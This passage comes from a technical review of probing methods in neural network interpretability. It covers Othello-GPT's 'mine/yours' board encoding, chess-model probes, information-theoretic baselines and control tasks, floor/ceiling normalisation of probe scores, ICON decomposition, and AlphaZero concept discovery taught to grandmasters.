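The two scores for untrained networks are far apart, and neither paper explains why. The lower one, 37%, looks too low, because always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time and a well-fitted probe should at least match that. It is close to the score for picking one of three labels at random, so the cause probably lies in how Nanda and colleagues fitted or scored this baseline. The 73.3% is a safer figure for comparison, and the mine/yours probe still scores far above it. Part of the mine/yours probe's accuracy doesn't depend on flips, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports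 80.8% for a linear probe given only where each player placed discs, compared with 98.6% from the hidden state.

Hazineh and colleagues also measured the readout's accuracy layer by layer. With mine/yours labels, it was already 90.8% after the first layer and rose to 99.5% by the sixth. With black/white labels, it stayed between 74.9% and 75.8%. A linear readout worked even on a single-layer network, which played legal moves about 95% of the time.

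### Why the labels matter

Colour depends on two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when Black is to play and −1 when White is. With black as 1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is the product m·t:

| Disc | Turn | m | t | Colour, m·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
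| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the hidden state holds m and t along two directions. A linear probe can compute only a·m + b·t + c from them, where a and b are weights and c is a constant. Matching the colour in the first row requires a + b + c = 1, and matching it in the last row requires −a − b + c = 1. Adding these two equations gives c = 1. Adding the equations for the two middle rows gives c = −1, so no linear probe can match all four rows.

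Requiring only the correct sign doesn't help, because the first and last rows would then need a positive c and the middle rows a negative one. If the four cases are equally common, the best fit sets a, b and c to zero, and the probe can only guess the colour. The black/white scores of about 75% in the later studies are close to the 73.5% expected from guessing the colour at random.

A nonlinear probe can compute the product from just two sums:

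m·t = max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1.

Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, the probe identified the colours correctly but performed the last step of the calculation itself.

The same argument works in reverse, since m is also the product of colour and t. If the network had encoded only colour and turn along fixed directions, the black/white probe would have succeeded and the mine/yours probe would have failed. The experiment could have gone either way, so its result is evidence about how this network represents the board.

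A network that tracks discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white can use one set of rules for both players, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour those are. The attention heads, which select the earlier tokens a layer draws information from, are consistent with this. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both found heads that attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

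### What a failed probe can mean

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher picked the wrong concept, as happened with Othello-GPT. A person sees black and white pieces on the board, and Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting such preconceptions onto a network.

Nanda and colleagues use gravity to illustrate the problem. The gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. If a network computing this force had a neuron whose activation equaled the squared distance, it would be correct to call that neuron either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

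If researchers may redefine a concept after every failure, they can explain away almost any evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The Othello case is more convincing because the new labels came from patterns in single neurons and then passed tests they could have failed, such as the transfer between Black's and White's positions and edits that changed the predicted moves. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both studies, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

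### Flipped discs, empty squares and late positions

Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped. Each move flips only a few discs, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and most of the discs it picks out did flip. The score rose from 0.75 at the first layer they probed to 0.97 at the sixth. The flipped discs all belong to the player who just moved, so they carry the label "yours", and the probe has to distinguish them from the other discs with that label.

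This result surprised them because a program would need a list of flipped discs to update the board move by move, and a transformer can't carry out 60 such updates one after another. They took it as a hint about how the network computes the board, but didn't work out the method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used the board and flipped-disc probes to check whether decision trees fitted to single neurons had picked up the right features.

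Empty squares are simpler, because a square is empty if no move has been played there. The first layer's attention step brings information about earlier moves to the current token. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before that step and 98.9% of the time immediately after it.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network works out the board before the legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's own output step, applied directly to the hidden state, ranked the legal moves first. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board. This happened more often towards the end, where the probes also became less accurate. With few empty squares left, most of them legal moves, the network may be able to use shortcuts that don't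 need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the discs that made the moves legal.

### Chess from written moves

Othello-GPT learned from random games. The board was harder to read from a network trained on about 110,000 human championship games, and the nonlinear probe's error on that network never fell below 9.4%. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the cause was too little data and turned to chess, where human games are plentiful.

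Karvonen trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million chess games from Lichess. The networks read each game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. More than 99% of the moves they produced were legal. The probes classified each square as empty or as one of 12 pieces (six types in two colours). On games outside the training data, the best probe was right on 99.6% of squares for the larger network and 99.1% for the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks scored about 75%, probably largely because many squares are empty or hold pieces that have not moved. Probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller network, and reached a similar accuracy only at layer 12 of the larger one.

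Karvonen used one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set the turn never changes, so "white" always means "mine" or always means "yours", and the product problem doesn't arise. The result shows that the board is linearly decodable once the turn is known, but not whether the network represents pieces as white and black or as mine and yours.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used fixed white and black labels and did not train separate probes for the two players. They read the last layer of 12-layer transformers trained on several collections of chess games. Probes fitted after the transformers were trained classified 82% to 97% of squares correctly, depending on the network. The probes tend to predict "empty", which inflates their accuracy late in the game, when most squares are empty. On only the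 squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one, accuracy was 56% to 93%.

The upper end of that range is too high for networks that hold only "mine", "yours" and the turn, so at least some chess networks must have made colour itself fairly easy to read. This may be because chess pieces never change colour, so a network can fix a piece's colour once, whereas an Othello disc may flip many times. A piece's square may also help the probes identify its colour, since White's pieces start on one side of the board and Black's on the other. Balogh and Jelasity found only a weak link between the decoded board and the predicted moves, so good readouts did not mean that the networks relied on the board.

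Karvonen's networks also encoded information about the players' skill. A linear probe could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Weaker players tend to make different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next move, even though no board position determines a player's rating.

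### Do different networks form the same board?

Most of the Othello results come from a single architecture. But Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs and sizes on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

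Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of fitting a probe for each square. They looked for a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped states and the second model's own. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities for pairs of models ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

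It is weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. Two models could have similar hidden states because both encode the latest move and how far the game has gone, even if neither represents the board. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on that little data still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so their hidden states may be a poor guide to those of the models that had mastered the rules.

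### Shared structure in 192 directions

A linear probe for the Othello board uses 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and label. Nothing in the probe relates "mine on C4" to "mine on C5" or to "yours on C4". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these directions share parts.

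Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It also learns a linear map that turns the hidden state h into a small matrix B(h). The score for label c on square s is

score(s, c) = r_s · B(h) f_c.

The probe uses the same vector for "mine" on every square, and the same vector for C4 with every label. For any square and label, the score is still a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so each pair has its own direction in the space of hidden states. But the probe must build all 192 directions from 64 square vectors, 3 label vectors and one shared map.

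With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each label, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, or 57.5% of the 98,304 in the ordinary probe. Two numbers per label are enough because one can separate empty from occupied squares and the other "mine" from "yours". To check whether any compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues approximated the ordinary probe's 192 directions by combinations of fewer directions, the standard way to compress such a set. This reached only 85% accuracy with about the same number of parameters, and needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. Splitting each direction into a square part and a label part therefore captures structure that general compression misses at the same size.

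The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never saw. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns predicted how similar their vectors were, with an r² of 0.54. Some of this comes from the game, because neighbouring discs tend to change together. To measure that part, Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden states with artificial ones, built by adding a random vector for each square and its label, and fitted the same probe. The r² fell to 0.24. On boards with a random label on each square, it was 0.03.

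The probe separates squares from labels, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT stores or uses the two separately. With 64 numbers per square instead of 52, the probe can give every square its own independent vector, and it is then the ordinary linear probe in another form.

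## How much of a probe score the input already explains

The input to a network already determines the value of every concept, and the layers can only keep or lose that information. A high probe score is therefore hard to interpret.

Information theory makes the puzzle precise. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For a yes/no concept that is true in half of all positions, the uncertainty is one bit, and the board removes all of it. The data processing inequality is the theorem that, for any function t,

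I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A hidden state is a function of the input, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied this to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). BERT is a language model that computes a hidden state for each word from the whole sentence. As long as no two sentences produce the same hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so the result of using a probe to measure that information is known in advance.

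### Information that a limited reader can use

An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless until someone does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is reading. They first fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and then define the predictive V-information as

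I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Both terms measure surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is the ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing the input, for example by decrypting it, can raise this difference. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more carefully, saying that the inequality still holds because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

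The information a probe can extract about the colour of an Othello disc depends on the kind of probe. If a hidden state encodes only which player's turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, with all four combinations equally common, a probe with unlimited computing power can recover the full bit of information about the disc's colour, but a linear probe can do no better than chance. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

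For graded concepts and linear readers, V-information is r² in different units. Let the reader predict a concept c with a bell curve of fixed variance ½, centred on the probe's output ĉ. Its surprise is then (c − ĉ)² plus a constant. Without the hidden state, the best centre is the average of c, and the mean squared error equals the variance of c. Subtracting the two gives

I_V(h → c) = Var(c) − mean squared error = r² · Var(c).

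If a concept has variance 4 and the best linear probe leaves a mean squared error of 1, the usable information is 3 and r² is 0.75. This score depends on both the hidden state and the type of probe. To learn what the network contributed, researchers need to know how well the concept can be predicted from the input alone.

### What each baseline rules out

The simplest baseline is the same probe fitted to the raw input, such as AlphaZero's layer 0. For language models, researchers often use fixed word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of such vectors, at labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the labels had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT left 0.23, so BERT's use of context removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than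 fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish it did worse, which would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's hidden state also identifies the word. But real probes learn from limited data, and the fixed vectors were evidently easier to learn from.

A probe on an untrained network shows how much the architecture contributes to the score. Random weights still combine information from different parts of the input, which can itself help a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. On an untrained layer above the same word vectors, it scored 96.3%, so by accuracy alone, training the second layer made almost no difference.

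Random labels test the probe and the fitting procedure. If every position gets its own random label, as in the AlphaZero study, no probe can predict the labels of new positions. A score above zero would reveal a fault, such as test data leaking into the training set. But this baseline can't detect a probe that memorises the answers for recurring items, because those items get a new random label each time they appear.

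Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect that kind of memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only if it can identify the word and has memorised its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

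| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random label per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but far better at memorising arbitrary labels. It often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" in a way the language model did not.

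The linear probe's selectivity was higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first layer (26.0) or the untrained one (20.6). Words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must have relied less on memorised words to reach its 96.6% accuracy there.

A control task is useful only if it matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled controls. The average margin was 0.28 for one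 model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### How powerful a probe should be

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour weak probes, since a powerful one can learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite choice. If T is the label and R the hidden state, then any probe q satisfies

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average surprise. A better probe has a lower surprise and so gives a closer estimate of the information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a hidden state encoding it, and researchers should always use the best probe they can get.

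They also object to control tasks. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and returns the most common label for unseen words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that learns a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective one tested, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain information about random labels. A hidden state that identifies a word does contain this information, because the word determines the label assigned to it. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right.

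Pimentel and colleagues are right that a layer can't contain more information than the input, but as they acknowledge, this means that measuring information alone is not a useful way to study the network. A perfect probe would get the same score from the raw input as from any layer that loses no information, so its score would describe the language or the game rather than the network. They recommend studying how easy the information is to extract, but don't propose a way to measure it.

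*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels with its help. In this setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, which takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per label if there are 45 parts of speech. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They repeat this with increasingly large blocks, so a probe that learns from fewer examples lets Alice send fewer bits.

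On ELMo's first layer, a large nonlinear probe correctly predicted 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones, a gap of less than six points. But sending the random labels took 515 kilobits, more than five times the 96 needed for the real ones. A powerful probe is therefore less of a problem if its score reflects how hard the labels were to learn.

A linear probe avoids much of this problem because its simple form is fixed in advance, but it still memorises a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random labels. It also can't replace the other baselines, because a simple description of the input might predict the concept just as well.

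### A floor, a ceiling and the room between them

Pranjal Garg turns this comparison into a scale in *How High Is 0.6?*. Let T be the value to predict and I everything the network receives. The researcher chooses a restricted description O of the input that leaves out the computation of interest. The floor is the best score that any predictor can reach from O, and the ceiling is the best that any can reach from I. For graded values,

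floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T),

where E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance left in T once O is known. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

An r² of 0.6 gives U = 0.5 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, U = 1 if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.6, and U = 0 if the floor is also 0.6. If a probe scores below the floor, its score is no evidence of anything beyond O. Garg estimates the floor by fitting a ridge regression, a small neural network and two tree-based models to O, picking the best one on one set of data and scoring it on another.

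A statistics problem with known answers shows why the ceiling matters. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of 32 simulated studies. The input contained each study's result and its sampling variance σᵢ². The studies also differed by a hidden variance τ², which the network had to infer from how much their results disagreed. The probe's target was log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which measures the studies' combined precision, and O contained only the sampling variances.

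| Data | Floor | Probe r² | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

On the noisier studies, the raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell too, because noisy results contain less information about τ². The probe recovered about the same share of what was available. Conditional probing, an earlier method, measures how much a score improves when the probe gets the hidden state in addition to a baseline. Here that improvement roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31. Without a ceiling, this drop would have wrongly suggested that the hidden states had become worse.

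Headroom can also disappear when the target barely depends on the hidden quantity, because O already predicts the target well, which raises the floor.

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed floors from three summaries of the moves, none of which simulates a flip. The move number and the square's position are enough for an accuracy of 0.62. Adding whether a player used the square in the last four moves, and how far it is from the latest one, raises this to 0.66. Adding who placed a disc there, and how long ago, raises it to 0.80 for black/white/empty and 0.81 for mine/yours/empty. Garg then fitted new probes to Li and colleagues' released network. With black/white/empty labels, the linear probe scored 0.74, which gives

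U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

With mine/yours/empty labels, the probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, so a summary that ignores flips can't account for its score. The probe recovered about 92% of the headroom (U, computed from unrounded scores).

The U of −0.30 exaggerates the black/white probe's failure, because the probe is linear but the floor comes from a tree-based model. With a linear model for the floor too, the floor is 0.76 and U is −0.07. The conclusion is the same, since adding the hidden state to the summary lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black/white labels and raised it by 0.18 for mine/yours labels.

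A nonlinear black/white probe scored 0.89, which is 45% of the way from the 0.80 floor to a perfect score. That score is probably too low, because Garg fitted the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be about 91% of the way.

U depends on the choice of O. A summary that estimated flips by a rule of thumb would raise the floor and lower U. AlphaZero's scores could be checked the same way. Stockfish's total score includes material, so fitting a floor to piece counts would show how much of the r² of 0.75 reflects something subtler than material.

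### Places, truth and users

Garg also computed floors for three well-known claims about Llama-2, a family of language models. Here O consists of counts of short sequences of letters, and in some cases words, so the floor measures how well a predictor can do from the wording without a language model. Predicting a city's location from its name takes outside knowledge, so the ceiling can't be estimated, and Garg set it to 1. The values of U are approximate because this ceiling makes positive values too low, while a floor that misses some cues makes them too high.

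Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Llama-2 represents where places are and when things happened, with these r² scores for a smaller and a larger model:

| Target | Floor | Probe (7B / 70B model) | U (7B / 70B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
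| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about its location, partly because some names include a state. But the probes recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained for places worldwide and in the US, so those claims hold up. The claim about New York City does not, because the larger model's score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the spelling-only floor (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but a larger model could also be better at using cues in the names, which often contain a borough or a number.

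Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear direction separates true statements from false ones. For statements comparing two numbers, wording alone predicts the truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so the success of a probe trained and tested on them is weak evidence for such a direction. The evidence is much better when probes are tested on a different kind of statement, where wording doesn't explain their accuracy. Probes trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations were right 97% of the time, while the wording-based predictor got 49%, no better than guessing. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations also worked on negated translations, with 96% to 99% accuracy against a floor of 50%.

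Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy. The wording-based predictor reached 92% to 98%, and each probe's accuracy fell within the predictor's confidence interval. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, the probed model's family, had generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of clues. When Garg trained the predictor on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues came from the writing style of the model playing the user. The probed model may still represent these user attributes, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

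### When two concepts go together

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still be reading a different concept that correlates with the intended one. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on statements like "sixty is larger than forty" and tested them on statements with "smaller than". Guessing would get 50%, but the probe was right 7% of the time in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. The 13B probe was therefore giving almost exactly the reverse of the truth. A probe that read whether the first number is larger would be wrong on every "smaller than" statement. It would also be right on every "larger than" statement, so a test using only those statements couldn't distinguish it from a probe that read truth.

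*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in medical imaging, where age, sex, income and health are often correlated. The method divides the variance of the hidden state among all the supplied concepts together, including the outcome that the network predicts, instead of predicting each concept from the hidden state. It first finds a weighted sum of concepts and a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes that pattern from both and looks for another, continuing until a new pattern would add almost nothing. Within each pattern, it assigns variance to the concept with the largest weight first. Concepts with smaller weights get only the variance that those with larger weights don't explain. The method reports variance that no concept explains as a separate share.

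Suppose a hidden unit equals concept A, and concept B has a correlation of 0.6 with A. A separate linear probe for B would get an r² of 0.36. A joint analysis of A and B would attribute all of the unit's variance to A and none to B.

Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated images, where they knew which concepts affected the hidden states. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant ones rose 8 to 12 times with linear probes and at most 1.2 times with ICON. They also added an image of a microscope lens to some melanoma pictures in a test set for skin-cancer networks. For a network that had never seen the lens in training, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly it correlated with melanoma in the test pictures, while the linear probe gave it as much as 12% as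 the correlation grew. When networks had learned to use the lens as a clue, the importance ICON gave it for the output rose to 43%.

Two networks that read brain scans were a harder test, because nobody knew the right answer. One was meant to detect binge drinking and was right 60.0% of the time. ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex, while linear probes also pointed to binge drinking itself and several health measures. When the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing, which supports ICON's result. The other network predicted age. Among concepts other than age, probes ranked employment status highest, but a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the prediction after controlling for age and the other leading concepts. The same test found significant links for the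 three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age.

ICON handles correlated concepts much better than separate probes, but only those that the researcher supplies. In the age network, it left about 22% of the output's variance unexplained, and it can't distinguish missing concepts from nonlinear encoding as the reason. It also measures a concept's share of the variance, which may differ from the concept's influence. For example, a rare mating threat could decide a chess network's move while accounting for very little of the variance in its hidden states. Rane and colleagues describe the method as observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests.

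Two concepts that almost always agree are still a problem when both are on the list. If a researcher supplied "has the bishop pair" and "has two bishops" for positions from human games, ICON would give nearly all the credit to the one with the larger weight, even if the difference was slight.

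## Concept directions found without human labels

Probes for human-named concepts and the label-free matrix factorisation both left much of the later half of AlphaZero's network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues concluded that understanding those layers would take new techniques for discovering concepts. Similarly, in the chess transformer from *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, accuracy for human concepts drops to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

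### Directions from AlphaZero's own choices

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it by a vector v in the space of hidden states. No program computes the concept's true value, so there is nothing to check v against. They assume that concepts are linear and accept that the method will miss nonlinear ones.

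From a given position, AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play. Schut and colleagues took the network's hidden state at each depth t of the chosen line, z⁺(t), and at the same depth of a rejected line, z⁻(t). They then searched for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every depth t.

Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, which makes an accidental fit less likely.

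A vector of zeros satisfies the conditions as written, so a working version must require a gap of some fixed size. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the gap must be at least 1. If the chosen line's state minus the rejected line's is (2, 1) at the first depth and (2, −1) at the second, the smallest solution is v = (½, 0). The second number is higher for the chosen line at one depth and for the rejected line at the other, so v gives it zero weight.

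Schut and colleagues call these concepts dynamic because their conditions cover a sequence of positions. A static concept belongs to a single position, and its conditions are v·z ≥ 0 for each position where the concept is present. The researchers used static concepts, with human labels, only to validate the method. A single position doesn't determine a plan, but dynamic concepts avoid this problem because the search shows which plan AlphaZero selects.

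To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared the hidden states of 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmaster games. In the last layer of the network's body, the states from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857. The policy head showed a similar difference (6,771 against 6,544), while the raw input showed almost none (728 against 730). They therefore searched the last layer of the body and the policy head. The count is a rough guide, because any kind of variation between positions adds to it, whether or not it matters for play.

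### Filtering the candidates

A vector that meets the conditions is weak evidence by itself. Each of the two layers has 16,384 numbers, far more than the number of conditions a single position provides, so some vector will nearly always meet the conditions. Many of the vectors that Schut and colleagues found represented known concepts or applied to only one position.

Their first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines satisfied the conditions for the same v. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

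For the concepts shown in the study, students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Training on prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions more than training on random positions did, so at least part of the benefit is not specific to one concept.

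The second filter was for novelty. From the hidden states of AlphaZero's games and of human games, Schut and colleagues computed two sets of basis vectors and measured how well k vectors from each set could reproduce v:

novelty = error with human-game vectors − error with AlphaZero-game vectors.

They kept v only if AlphaZero's vectors did better for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. Both sets of hidden states come from AlphaZero's network, so the score measures how the positions in the two kinds of game differ, and a concept that human players know but rarely get to use could still pass.

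### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four current or former world champions could learn the concepts. Each participant received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

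| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster played the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes a black pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. A few moves later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better but would lose if the pawn were not on h6. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, but a grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

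Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls, all in whole puzzles and with a total gain of 11, require one of at least about 0.3. This puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero, instead of seven. Leaving out the three unchanged concepts, if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

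The grandmasters may also have improved for other reasons. Schut and colleagues mention differences in puzzle difficulty and the possibility that the lessons simply primed players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to priming. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, like the one they used for the student networks, would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

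Even a much larger improvement would not show that AlphaZero uses the direction v. The grandmasters and student networks saw only positions and AlphaZero's preferred play, and v only determined which positions they saw. Their improvement suggests that the positions v selects have something learnable in common. But a direction that merely correlated with such positions could also select them, even if changing it had no effect on AlphaZero's moves.

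To test whether AlphaZero uses v, researchers would have to change the hidden state along v and check whether AlphaZero's preference for the plan changes too. In a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues ran this kind of test for labelled strategic concepts, but not for the concepts they had discovered.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

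Schut and colleagues solve for one direction at a time, guided by the search. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once from the hidden states alone. It approximates each hidden state h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b,

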